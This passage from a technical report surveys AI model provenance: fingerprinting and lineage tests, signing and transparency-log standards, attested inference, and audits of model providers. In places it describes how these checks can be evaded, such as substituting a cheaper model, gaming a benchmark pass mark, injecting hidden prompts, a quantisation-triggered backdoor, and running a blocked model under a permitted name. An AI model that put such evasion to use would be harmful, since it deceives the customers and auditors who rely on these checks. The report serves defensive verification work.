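where *μ̄* is the average of the two. Suppose the suspect agrees with the claimed parent on 50% of 3,000 texts and with the closest control on 46%. Then *z* is 3.1, and a gap that large would occur by chance about once in a thousand times. With 500 texts, the same gap would occur about one time in ten, and the developer would have no case. The researchers accept a total risk of 5% across all the controls, so they use stricter thresholds when there are more of them.

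The method was tested on two collections of models from Hugging Face, more than 600 in total, with between 30 million and 4 billion weights each. With 3,000 texts, 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct (precision), and it found 80–90% of the real descendants (recall).

| Collection | Texts per model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 billion weights | 500 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 1–4 billion weights | 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
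| Under 1 billion weights | 500 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| Under 1 billion weights | 2,000 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Using more texts finds more descendants but lowers precision, which is unusual for a statistical test. Precision falls because unrelated models can also resemble each other, for example if they were trained on similar data. With enough texts, the test detects these weaker similarities and wrongly classifies the models as related.

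The test's precision depends heavily on the controls. When the researchers used only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones. The collection of models under 1 billion weights included specialised ones, and if the controls for a coding model are all general-purpose, any other coding model will look like its parent. The insurer would need controls that also write claims letters or similar documents. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that the suspect's owner isn't trying to evade the test.

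### Copied weights or copied answers

A distilled student starts from fresh weights, so it doesn't inherit its teacher's signature. Thakur and Khoury's distilled models scored about 0.002, the same as unrelated models, even though they chose the same top token as their teachers 79% of the time. Independently trained models matched the teachers' top token about 1.4 percentage points less often.

By the formula above, a gap of 1.4 points is significant with 10,000 texts but not with 3,000. With enough texts, an output test could therefore report a match for a student that contains none of its teacher's weights.

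| Test | What it needs | How a distilled student looks | Shows which model came first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual signature | Both sets of weights, same shape | Unrelated | No |
| MDIR | Both sets of weights | Unrelated, if its seed differs | No |
| Comparing activations | Both sets of weights and sample texts | Possibly related | No |
| Comparing next tokens | Replies only | Possibly related | No |
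| Planted fingerprint | Replies and a secret key | Unrelated, unless its training text included the key | Yes, if the owner committed to the key in advance |

If the start-up's weights are public, the developer can test both the replies and the weights. Closely matching replies without matching weights point to distillation or similar training data, but the tests can't distinguish between the two. If the weights are private, output tests alone can't establish that the start-up copied the developer's weights.

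### Fingerprints planted on purpose

A developer can prepare for such a dispute by planting a fingerprint before release. It trains the model to answer a meaningless key, such as a random string, with a particular value, such as "586a99". Each of those six characters has 16 possibilities, so an unrelated model would guess the value about once in 17 million tries. Matching two such pairs by chance is practically impossible.

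Zhang cites Llama3-V, which copied the Chinese model MiniCPM. The keys in that case were rare oracle-bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing, and the values were the corresponding modern characters. Few other developers would have taught their models to read these inscriptions.

Newer work makes fingerprints easier to insert. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) generates the weight changes directly from a text description and reports a 99% success rate on Qwen2.5-0.5B. That rate measures whether the fingerprint works after insertion. Keeping it through later training is harder. Thakur and Khoury cite a 2022 survey of watermarks for image classifiers, in which none reliably survived both fine-tuning and pruning.

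The thief can also plant its own fingerprint in the copy, so that both companies have a key that works on the disputed model. But only the real owner's key also works on the original, which shows that the disputed model is the copy. The owner should publish a hash of the keys and values before releasing the model, to prevent arguments that it invented the key afterwards. None of this helps with models already released without a fingerprint.

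### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building it from Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-14B. According to zhangxinyue (2025), the unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The group's paper is *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025).

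Each layer of a language model has four attention matrices. The researchers compute the standard deviation of each matrix, which measures how spread out its numbers are. This gives four curves per model, with one point per layer. They rescale the curves so that only their shapes matter, then calculate how closely two models' curves correlate.

For Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most of the other pairs among the twelve models Yoon and colleagues compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The two models' curves for the feed-forward layers, the other main part of each block, also looked alike. To show that such curves can reveal upcycling, Yoon and colleagues used Qwen1.5-MoE, which its developers openly built from a smaller Qwen model. Its curves remained close to the smaller model's. Separately, zhangxinyue reported that Huawei's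 published code contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (*Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, The Star, 2025) and that Huawei had trained it on its own Ascend chips. The lab acknowledged using open-source code and said it had followed the licences and marked the components (*Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, The Decoder). By then, the accusation had disappeared from GitHub, where the group had posted it, although an archived copy remained.

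The copyright notice is weak evidence because it shows only that Huawei reused Qwen's code, which is consistent with Huawei's reply. Developers often reuse the code that defines an architecture and then train their own weights.

The correlations are stronger evidence, but the method reduces the millions of numbers in each matrix to one. Correlation is also high for any two curves that rise and fall together. For example, the sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, 20, 30, 45 have a correlation of 0.99. Two companies with similar training recipes might get similar curves without copying.

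Yoon and colleagues show that real descendants keep their parent's curves, but an accusation also needs evidence that unrelated models almost never reach 0.927. They didn't measure how often unrelated models do, and their data include pairs within the Qwen family that reach 0.9. The paper is also careless in places, giving Pangu's training length as 13 trillion tokens in one section and 15 trillion in another.

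Huawei's denial didn't settle the matter either. The news reports of its statement don't mention any checkpoints or training logs. Early checkpoints would have let an outsider check whether the weights started from random values, as in Jia and colleagues' proof-of-learning scheme.

Both sets of weights are public, so anyone can run a more detailed test. Zhang's comparison of 25 models includes Pangu Pro MoE, listed as a model of "unclear origin", though Zhang says the method isn't designed to accuse anyone directly. A similar training recipe would be a far less plausible explanation for a match across thousands of columns than for a match between a few curves. Alibaba would still have to show, from release dates and other records, which model came first.

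### False matches when there are many candidates

In the Pangu dispute, the accusers named one parent. A regulator or a site like Hugging Face might instead want to search for a model's unknown parent. Suppose it compares the start-up's model with 1,000 unrelated models, using a test that wrongly reports a match 1% of the time. It should expect about ten false matches, and the chance of getting none is less than one in 20,000. If the real parent is also among the candidates and the test detects it 90% of the time, the search returns about eleven matches on average, and each has roughly an 8% chance of being the parent.

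To keep the chance of even one false match below 5%, the test could be wrong no more than once in 20,000 comparisons, which is hard to demonstrate. Thakur and Khoury set their threshold at the highest score among independent models of the same shape. With *n* such models, the smallest false-match rate they can demonstrate is 1/(*n* + 1). They had seven for Llama-2-7B, so the lowest rate they could demonstrate was 12.5%, despite the huge gap in scores. Demonstrating a rate of 1% would take 99 independent models, and one in 20,000 would take 19,999. MDIR avoids this problem by calculating its false-match rate from theory, but the theory assumes that the models started from different random weights.

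The precision that Nikolić and colleagues report has a similar limit, because most of the models in their collections were descendants of a model on the list. The same test would produce a larger share of false matches in a search where most models aren't descendants. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) offers a different guarantee. Its method returns a set of candidates that contains every true relative with at least a chosen probability. This limits the risk of missing the parent, but the set may also include unrelated models.

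A searcher can reduce false matches by using two tests that fail for different reasons. Similar training data can cause false matches in a comparison of replies, but it didn't do so with MDIR in Zhang's experiment. The regulator could screen all 1,000 candidates by their replies, then compare weights for the ten or so that remain. If the weight test also has a 1% error rate and its errors are independent of the first test's, the expected number of false matches falls from ten to 0.1.

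## Working groups and their agendas

If a model's parent has been recorded, a regulator doesn't have to search a thousand models to find it. Several organisations are trying to make such records routine, and others are working on proofs that would hold even if the record-keeper lied. By December 2026 these groups had finished formats for signing model files and for logging signed statements of any kind. Proposals for linking a reply to the model that wrote it still came only from individuals, and several had lapsed.

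### After file signing

On 29 September 2025, the Coalition for Secure AI's governing board approved a paper recommending OMS, the OpenSSF's 2025 model-signing format. The paper is guidance, not a formal standard.

CoSAI describes three levels of signing. At the first, the publisher signs the model's files. At the second, signatures also link the model to its dependencies, such as its parent model. At the third, the publisher also signs claims about how it made and tested the model, and the customer's software checks those claims against the customer's own rules. If the insurer's contractor signs only the finished weights, it is at the first level. A signed link to the approved model as the parent would put it at the second. A signed, full training record that software checks automatically would put it at the third.

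Most supply chains will mix these levels. The insurer might want full training records while the developer of the base model signs only its files. CoSAI advises that the insurer's software then fall back on the checks it can still do. This is practical, but an attacker could remove an embarrassing training record from a model and leave the file signature in place, so that the software treats the model as if its publisher only signed files. The insurer could prevent this by keeping a list of what each publisher normally supplies and rejecting anything less.

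This agenda mostly assumes that the publisher is honest and that the danger comes from thieves, intruders, insiders and redistributors. CoSAI claims that signing makes publishers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", which goes too far. A signature can show that a faulty file is not the one the publisher released, but if the publisher did release it, the signature helps to prove who is responsible.

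CoSAI also wants signing to work with confidential computing, with federated learning (training on data that stays with its separate owners) and on small devices. It would like software to generate compliance reports directly from signed records. It gives no dates for these goals.

### Asserting and computing

Under C2PA's guidance, a record of a claims letter would be the provider's signed statement that a certain model wrote it.

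The W3C's *AI Computed Provenance Community Group* works from the principle "Computed ≠ Asserted", meaning that a system has to prove it computed a result, not just say so. The W3C, which develops web standards, hosts the group, but community group specifications are not W3C standards. The group plans a specification for AI-assisted science and engineering, a test suite, and guidelines to stop any single company from controlling the protocol. It has a chair, Hans-Martin Will, and a mailing list, but its page lists no specification yet.

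A related group, which W3C (2026) announced on 5 April, covers AI agents, programs that take actions for a user. The group is looking for an agreed way to prove what an agent did, in what order, and whether anyone altered the record afterwards.

### The IETF's log for signed statements

The most finished work comes from an IETF working group called SCITT, which stands for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. Its published standards are not specific to AI, but the contractor could use them for its training record:

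1. The contractor signs the record. If the record is large or confidential, it can sign only the hash, in a format that became a standard on 13 July 2026 (RFC 9995).
2. It sends the signed statement to a transparency service, which checks the statement against the service's own rules and adds it to an append-only log.
3. The service returns a receipt, a signed proof that the statement is in the log. The receipt format became a standard on 30 June 2026 (RFC 9942).
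4. The contractor attaches the receipt to the statement, and the insurer can check both later.

Sigstore's public log, Rekor, already does something similar. SCITT aims to let different services do the job in the same way. IETF (2026) slides for the group's meeting in Vienna on 24 July describe a test in which participants registered one signed statement with two independent services that build their logs differently, and both receipts passed. The architecture is a published standard (RFC 9943), although five of its examples contain syntax errors. The interface for submitting statements had been approved and was in the final editing queue.

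The same slides also report a problem from a hackathon. Seven parties brought different kinds of records, and each converted its records to bytes in its own way before hashing them. One party discovered "the hard way" that it had to hash an identifier's raw bytes, not the text that represents them. For example, the identifier 7c1e is two bytes as a raw value but four characters as text, so the two hashes differ. Steven Mih of the Action State Group asked the working group to adopt a common rule based on Mih's own draft. Without a common rule, an auditor needs a separate procedure for every kind of record.

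Anton Sokolov of the Tyche Institute showed another way for checks to mislead. In his example, an agent's record has a valid signature and a valid receipt, but the attached hardware report was generated for an old nonce. The record is genuine, but the stale report can't support the claim that a trustworthy machine produced it. Sokolov wants software to keep the verified part, reject the combined claim and report which check failed. If the insurer saw only a green tick for the log entry, it could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

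The AI proposals at the meeting were requests that had not been adopted. Evangelos Haleplidis presented one from CoEvolution, an EU-funded research project. It would describe a model in a set of linked CycloneDX documents covering its datasets, risks, assessments and defences, and register each document as a separate statement. Separate registration would suit the insurer because a new risk assessment wouldn't require signing the dataset list again.

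It was unclear whether the group would take on such work. With the architecture and interface complete, the chairs offered three options: finish and close, rewrite the charter to include the new proposals, or keep an informal list of uses that other groups could develop.

### Individual drafts on replies and model history

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF. It expires after six months unless somebody renews it, and it has no official standing unless a working group adopts it. The IETF's steering group must still approve an adopted draft before it becomes a standard. One of SCITT's receipt formats took six and a half months to get from the call for adoption to the steering group.

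Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Inference Chain for AI Agent Computational Provenance*, propose a way for an AI agent to prove which model it used. The four work at JPMorgan Chase, Oracle, Telefónica and Aryaka. When an agent asks another company's server to do something, it presents an access token. The draft would add two fields to the token, one for a Merkle root over the agent's evidence and one for the address where the server can fetch the evidence. Each piece of evidence contains a hash identifying the model, a hash of the output, and either a hardware report or a zero-knowledge proof. The server decides how much to check. It might ignore the evidence when the agent only reads data, check the hardware report before a payment, and require both a hardware report and a zero-knowledge proof when a regulator is involved.

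In March, the draft's estimated limit for zero-knowledge proofs was about 100 million weights. In November, FlashProve handled a model 4,000 times larger. Krishnan and colleagues had expected proofs that were kilobytes in size and took milliseconds to check, but FlashProve's are far larger and slower to check. The draft's design can accommodate them because the token carries only the root.

One of their sample rules has a more serious weakness because it blocks outdated models by name. The proof covers the model's hash but not its name, so a dishonest agent could run a blocked model under a permitted name. The receiver should check the hash instead. Like Intel and AMD, Krishnan and colleagues leave physical attacks on the hardware out of the usual threat model.

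The IETF's *Secure Patterns for Internet CrEdentials (spice)* listed the draft in spring 2026 as related to that working group, which deals with digital credentials. The group had not adopted it, although the same list marked other outside drafts as candidates. In June, *AFiR* (Rotzin, 2026) proposed a variant that replaces trusted hardware with receipts whose signatures are meant to withstand quantum computers.

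*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) covers more of the chain. The training data, the weights, any quantised copy, the deployment and the reply each get a signed record containing the hash of the previous one. With every reply, the provider would send a standard set of web headers containing its signature, the model's name, a hash of the weights, the time and a nonce. A customer could then follow the records back to the training data.

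Sharif also addresses the broken link that quantisation causes. The record for a quantised copy identifies the original weights and lists the rounding error in each layer, so an unusually large error could reveal tampering. This check might miss an attack that Sharif cites, in which a model behaves well at full precision and badly once quantised. If ordinary rounding is enough to trigger the bad behaviour, the errors will look normal.

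As with any signed record, the bigger problem is that a dishonest provider can sign a false one. The deployment record can include a hardware report, which would make this harder. Old letters are also hard to check. Sharif recommends replacing the keys that sign replies at least monthly and removing each old key from the public list after 30 days. If a customer sues the insurer two years later, the insurer will need the provider's archive to verify its own letter, unless it saved the key.

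Other drafts address narrower parts of the problem. *Attested Inference Receipt*, submitted to the IETF in March, ties a model's identity to hashes of the prompt and reply, but only on Intel TDX and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. A February draft (IETF, 2026) defines hardware-attestation claims about an agent's weights and training data. Anthonysamy, de Haas and Mathur (2026), in *A Standard for Claiming Transparency and Falsifiability*, propose a format for companies to state how outsiders can check their security and privacy claims.

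Another IETF draft borrows from the methods used to detect forged e-mail. The provider states in its public internet records whether it signs every reply. If it does, a missing signature is evidence that something is wrong, so an attacker can't escape detection by removing the signature.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is the most active of these proposals. Suppose a user asks an agent for a cheap flight, the request passes through agents at a booking agency and an airline, and the user ends up with a non-refundable business-class ticket. Each party would keep its own records under a shared identifier, so that an auditor can find who made the mistake. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that an agent's records about itself can't settle such a dispute alone, so their design allows for independent storage, hardware attestation and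 a SCITT log.

The table gives the date on which each draft lapses if nobody renews it.

| Draft | Latest version | Lapses |
|---|---|---|
| *Attested Inference Receipt* | 12 March 2026 | 13 September 2026 |
| Krishnan and colleagues, inference chain | 17 March 2026 | 19 September 2026 |
| Sharif, model lifecycle | 31 March 2026 | 2 October 2026 |
| Anthonysamy and colleagues, transparency claims | 3 June 2026 | 5 December 2026 |
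| Rotzin, signed receipts | 12 June 2026 | 14 December 2026 |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz, agent auditing | 7 September 2026 | 11 March 2027 |

No working group appears to have adopted any of these drafts, and the three from March had expired, apparently without being replaced. Supporters of the auditing work have asked for an IETF session to form a working group called *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, and they have a draft charter. None of the four new groups in the IETF chair's report for July deals with AI provenance. The only group the IETF announced between 5 and 18 November concerns web traffic.

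### The AViD workshop and verification between rivals

On 17 May 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a closed workshop on evidence about AI development in San Francisco, with more than 100 researchers and engineers. The programme, *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026), covers how verification can work when an untrusted operator controls the machines.

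The summary *AViD Workshop 2026* describes five technical strands: confidential computing, zero-knowledge proofs, recomputation, physical sensors, and protection of the hardware and its supply chain. Verifiable inference, sometimes counted as a sixth, is better understood as a test case for the other methods.

Proving which version of a model is running got particular attention because current methods seem able to do it and customers would pay for it. An auditor could use the proof to check whether earlier test results still apply, and developers want it as protection against insiders who tamper with a model after deployment. Few other items on the agenda have such willing adopters, because a company gains little from proving that it didn't train something. The summary mentions Anthropic's public commitment to build a prototype of provable inference, which Anthropic met in November with FlashProve.

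Independent testers had a related request. Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, a privacy technology organisation, described audits in which the developer never hands over its model and the auditor never reveals its test questions. The insurer could also use such audits, because a provider that knew the claims letters in the insurer's test set could tune a cheaper model to do well on them.

Several proposals at the workshop dealt with data centres run by a rival state. Power sensors reveal only roughly what kind of work chips are doing, which can be an advantage because they leak fewer commercial secrets. Mauricio Baker of RAND suggested checking what is in the chips' memory. In one version, the verifier fills most of the memory with random data and asks questions that nobody can answer quickly without holding all of it. If the verifier's data takes up 75 of a GPU's 80 gigabytes, only 5 are left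 for hidden work. The participants also wanted systems that don't require replacing data-centre hardware, which would add cost and security worries.

The programme's open questions include how to find large training runs that nobody reported, count the computation used to produce synthetic data or a model for distillation, and tell an honest optimisation from a disguised cheat. The programme also calls for shared benchmarks and red-team exercises, in which researchers try to break a verification system. FlashProve, Training Witnesses and the confidential-computing products each came with tests designed by their own developers, so testing them against the same attacks would make their results easier to compare.

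Funding was available for some of this work in mid-2026. The organisers offered quick research grants until 8 June, and the funder Coefficient Giving ran an incubator for new organisations, with a deadline of 16 June. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, offered $10,000 for each winning proposal and help finding a team.

### Where the agendas conflict

| Group or proposal | Claim to be proved | Who might cheat | Gaps it names |
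|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF and CoSAI | These are the files the publisher signed | Thieves, intruders, insiders, redistributors | Linked records, partners at different levels, confidential computing |
| W3C computed-provenance group | A system computed this result | A vendor that asks for blind trust | Specification and test suite |
| IETF's SCITT group | Somebody made this statement and a log recorded it | A signer that later denies or changes it | Common rules for hashing records, several signers on one statement |
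| Krishnan and colleagues | This model produced this output | An agent or operator using a cheaper model | Zero-knowledge proofs for large models |
| Sharif | This reply descends from this training data | Anyone who tampers along the way, including the provider | Signatures that withstand quantum computers |
| *AViD Workshop 2026* | A developer's or state's account of its AI work is true | The operator of the data centre, up to a hostile state | Training evidence, physical tampering, confidential computing at scale |
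| Cankaya's proposal at MIRI | The declared work explains the data centre's traffic | A hostile state | Exact replay of everything on the cables |

The supply-chain groups focus on establishing who made a claim, but a treaty inspector also wants to know whether the claim is true. CoSAI's claimant model suits an insurer, which can change contractors after a false claim. A rival state can't rely on this approach, because the other side may already have the AI model by the time the state discovers that a training record is false.

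Signed files, log entries and proofs of replies cover work that a party chose to present, but a treaty also has to cover undisclosed work. The insurer doesn't need to know what else its provider's data centre is doing, and would not pay for sensors to find out.

The working groups also disagree about secrecy. Supply-chain records become more useful as they include more data, code and test results, but rival states would accept only checks that reveal almost nothing beyond whether the check passed.

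They could still share a common way to identify a model, but even the supply-chain proposals differ. OMS hashes the model's files and can combine the results into a root. Sharif hashes the weights themselves, layer by layer for large models. Krishnan and colleagues hash the weights together with the architecture. The same model would therefore have three unrelated identifiers, besides the root that Tinfoil computes.

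## What is in use and what is not

Most people who use AI models never see these identifiers. Two kinds of check ran at scale by December 2026: attestation that a phone or computer verifies automatically, and exam-style tests of companies that serve open models. Publishers could sign their weights but rarely did, judging by counts from 2023 and 2024. Cryptographic proofs of replies were still research code or early products.

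| Service or tool | Who runs it | Models | What a user can check alone | Who checks in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute | Apple, partly on Google's servers | Apple's own | Which server software the device accepted | Every device, automatically, and some researchers |
| Sealed Inference | 0G, a blockchain company | GLM-5 and others | Signed replies and a hardware report | Users who choose to |
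| Kimi Vendor Verifier | Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer | Moonshot's Kimi models | A provider's test scores against Moonshot's | Moonshot, and providers before a release |
| Auto Exacto | OpenRouter, a router | Models enrolled in its tests | Published scores for each provider | OpenRouter, on a regular schedule |
| Commit signing | Hugging Face | Any model whose publisher signs | Who signed a change to the files | Unclear, since few models have signatures |
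| FlashProve | Nobody, as a service | Mixture-of-experts models | A proof for each reply | Researchers |

### Attested services

Private Cloud Compute handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for the model on a phone or Mac. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues found in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) that summarising a text uses the cloud while proofreading stays on the device. The device checks the server's attestation automatically, and users can look up the servers' software in a log on the device. But the device doesn't tell them when it uses the cloud, and they can't restrict it to local models.

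Apple publishes the server software as compiled programs, which researchers can run in a virtual environment. It has released only part of the source code, and outsiders can't rebuild identical programs from it. A device can confirm that a server runs a program Apple approved, but anyone who wants to know exactly what that program does has to reverse-engineer it.

Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered the software on the device and confirmed that it follows Apple's published protocol. They then tested the servers by altering the tokens that authorise each request without identifying the user. A "one-time" token worked between two and five times. The servers also accepted a mixture of tokens from two different Macs, although Apple's documentation describes a check that should prevent this. A signature check in Apple's published code seemed to be switched off. These faults alone do not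 give an attacker access, because a valid token is still needed. But the last one suggests that reading the published code is not enough to know what the servers do.

Apple mainly promises privacy, saying that its servers don't store requests or use them for anything else. Dittmar and colleagues also tried to find out which model was answering. They had to disable some of a Mac's security features to send their own prompts. They judged from the replies that the model stayed the same from December 2025 to early March 2026, despite news of a new model in January. It scored slightly below Apple's published figure on a standard knowledge exam.

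In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors with TDX. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a public, append-only list of every Google machine in the system. For components that could leak user data, the attestation relies on at least two independent hardware vendors. This is a sensible response to the physical attacks on Intel and AMD servers, since a forged Intel report alone should not be enough to pass. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), who work at Google, wrote that the platform meets Apple's security goals. Apple said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer, and promised to publish the programs and give researchers access to live servers. The tests by Dittmar and colleagues ended before the expansion, so they don't cover Google's machines.

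Google has a similar service called Private AI Compute. Meta runs one for WhatsApp, and the attested TLS flaw affected that service.

Smaller companies sell attested inference to developers. 0G (2026) announced in March that every provider on its network runs on Intel TDX processors with NVIDIA H100 or H200 GPUs in confidential mode. Each server signs its replies, and users can download the hardware report. 0G claims this design makes unauthorised access to data "physically impossible at the hardware level". That claim was too strong even then, because the TEE.fail attack had extracted keys from current Intel servers five months earlier, and operators on 0G's network have the physical access the attack requires.

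0G also claims that the signature proves a reply is authentic and came from a genuine protected environment. Its announcement doesn't mention a check on the weights like Tinfoil's, so a customer can't tell from these claims whether GLM-5 wrote the reply.

Tinfoil's users can also leave the checking to software. According to *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), an unreviewed personal survey, Tinfoil's client program checks the hardware report and compares the model's root hash with the published value, so developers who use it don't have to write code for these checks. An insurer that had to download and read a report for every server would probably not keep doing it.

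### Testing the companies that serve open models

Moonshot built its verifier after users complained that Kimi models scored badly on benchmarks. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of the complaints to providers or users using the wrong sampling settings. Moonshot then compared other companies' services with its own and found widespread differences.

The verifier first checks that a service enforces the right settings, and stops if it doesn't. It then runs a five-minute test of reading text in images, followed by harder questions about images. Next, it gives the model competition mathematics problems that require very long answers, which can reveal cache errors and effects of low precision that short answers don't show. The last two tests cover tool calls, which are structured requests to use another program, and software engineering. Moonshot hasn't released the software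 engineering test because it needs a special isolated environment.

Moonshot's own service scored 91.0 on reading text in images, 78.8 on the harder image questions and 98.4 on mathematics. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. A company might do that once before choosing a provider, but is unlikely to do it every week. Moonshot has promised a public leaderboard, which would save customers from running the tests themselves.

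The tool-call test replays fixed conversations and compares the service's behaviour with Moonshot's, as EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains. Even an honest service can do badly on it. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer loaded the published weights of Kimi K2 into vLLM, ran the test's 4,000 requests and got poor results.

| Service | Tool calls attempted | Valid | Invalid |
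|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own | 1,286 | 1,286 | 0 |
| vLLM, first attempt | 248 | 218 | 30 |
| vLLM, after fixes | 1,325 | 1,007 | 318 |

Most of the failures came from one missing setting. Without it, vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to start its reply, so the model kept writing as though the user were still speaking. vLLM also mangled empty messages in the conversation history and rejected tool calls whose labels differed slightly from the expected format. The engineer and Moonshot's team fixed the prompt problems, and the number of valid tool calls more than quadrupled.

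The remaining errors were mostly calls to tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's own service prevents these by restricting which tokens the model can choose. Its perfect score therefore reflects both the model and the software around it, and a provider with the genuine weights could still score much lower. An auditor who treated a low score as evidence of a cheaper model would have wrongly accused an honest engineer.

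Routers face the same problem with many companies at once. In October 2025, OpenRouter introduced a hand-picked group of providers that handled tool calls more reliably. *Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025) explains the reasons. An automatic version followed in March 2026, described in *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026). It ranks providers by speed, the share of valid tool calls in real traffic, and benchmark scores, and moves the worst to the back of the queue.

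Invalid tool calls fell by 88% for GLM-5 and 80% for GLM-4.7, from about 8% of requests to about 1%. DeepSeek V3.2's score on a simulated airline help desk rose from 69% to 74%. The measurements covered only about two days, so the lasting gain may differ. Oliva found no measurable harm to tool calls from quantisation alone and attributes the failures to the software that converts the model's text into a tool call. vLLM's experience supports this. Oliva's finding also means that a provider could serve lower-precision weights than advertised without losing its place in the queue.

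The insurer would get none of this by default, because Auto Exacto applies automatically only to requests that involve tools, and a request for a plain claims letter doesn't. The insurer's requests would go through a ranking based on price, speed and reliability unless it added a suffix to the model's name.

According to OpenRouter's current documentation, *Auto Exacto*, the pass mark for a benchmark is the median score of all providers during roughly the first 21 days of testing, minus two standard deviations. But Oliva points out that providers differ most just after a model's release. A baseline from those weeks may therefore be too lenient. Suppose the median is 80%, the standard deviation is 4 points, and a provider that would otherwise score 80% sends a tenth of its requests to a model that scores 40%. Its average falls to 76%, which is still above the pass mark of 72%.

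A provider could also recognise benchmark questions and answer them with the genuine model. The real-traffic measure would be harder to fool, because any customer's request can count towards it.

Statistical tests are getting better at detecting partial substitution. In October 2026, *API-TAIL* tested 26 honest services on OpenRouter and had a false alarm rate of at most 6.9% on each. When a provider replaced 10% of replies, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It is useful for repeated monitoring, but a single alarm isn't enough to accuse a provider.

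Customers can also check for hidden prompts by comparing token counts, since most services report how many tokens each prompt contained. If the insurer sends 600 tokens and the provider reports 640, the provider has probably added a hidden instruction. *AgentProv* (2026) compared such counts on nine OpenRouter services and found signs of hidden prompts on five. The extra tokens don't show that the provider replaced the model, but they can make the results of other tests misleading. Model Equality Testing rejected all five services, perhaps because of the hidden prompts.

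The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) began publishing accuracy scores for providers in August. It runs the official weights on its own machines and counts that result as 100%. Its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* gives equal weight to 500 tool-calling tasks, 250 very hard questions and 25 questions about long documents, each repeated three or ten times.

For Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists eleven providers with scores between 95% and 101%. Databricks had the lowest score, and Parasail and Together AI slightly exceeded the reference, presumably by chance. Wang (2026), in *Moonshot vs Fireworks for Kimi K3 frontend agents*, found no reliable difference in quality between two of these providers over 60 web-design runs each. Wang adds that the model names don't show whether both companies used the same weights or precision.

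These results are much more reassuring than those of the audit of unofficial resellers, where nearly half the endpoints failed an identity check. The two kinds of test measure different things, but the insurer would be safer with a well-known provider. Zhang and colleagues advise anyone using a reseller to run a benchmark in at least three separate sessions and to be suspicious if accuracy varies by more than 5%. They also recommend repeating a few identity checks every day or every few thousand requests.

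### Signed weights

Hugging Face lets publishers sign each change to a model's files with their own long-lived keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which fewer than 2% of the site's models used this feature. The figure predates the OMS format and covers many models that hardly anyone downloads. The share could be quite different among the popular models that companies use.

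Other software sites show why optional signing tends to fail. Maven Central, the main site for Java packages, accepts only signed packages. The Python Package Index made signatures optional. Few publishers added them, users couldn't verify many of those that existed, and the maintainers dropped support in 2023. Model sites that want most weights signed will probably have to require signatures or create them automatically at upload. Meiklejohn and colleagues favour leaving the work to the sites, and in 2025 they were trying to build signing into them.

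Verifying signatures by default is harder than signing by default, because a download tool has to know whose signature to expect. If the site supplied that information, the insurer would be relying on one of the parties that signatures are supposed to protect it from. The insurer could avoid this by getting the developer's identity once from the developer and keeping it on file.

### Proofs in pilots and on blockchains

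According to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, neither Anthropic nor any other lab had plans to deploy FlashProve when it was released. Anthropic suggested uses ranging from consumer products to internal security, and said such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026)). For its internal traffic, Anthropic uses ordinary signatures, which take far less computation and suit a company that trusts its own keys.

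Attestable is trying to sell proofs. It launched on 11 August 2026 with $20 million in seed funding, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. The company lists two temporary limits, a window of 16,000 tokens and integer arithmetic for matrix products, and describes its speed figures as alpha results on one GPU. DeepProve, by Gailly and colleagues, has gone through review at CCS 2026, a computer security conference, but that doesn't mean customers are using it.

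Blockchain programs have a more immediate use for proofs. They can't run large models themselves, and their users don't want to rely on one company's word for the result. dcolley describes EZKL, a tool that converts models into a form a proof system can handle. It proves a simple linear regression in about 0.12 seconds, and proofs for larger models cost between $0.02 and $0.50 each on a data-centre GPU. These models are all small compared with those behind chatbots. One widely cited system needed about 150 seconds to prove each token from an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on a single processor core. At that speed, a 400-token claims letter would take nearly 17 hours.

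Other blockchain services rely on disputes instead of proofs. With ORA's opML service, a blockchain program receives its reply only after the challenge period. dcolley also lists Verde as running on Gensyn's main network since April 2026. EigenAI attaches a signed receipt to each reply so that someone can rerun the request later. None of this shows how many requests anyone disputes or reruns.

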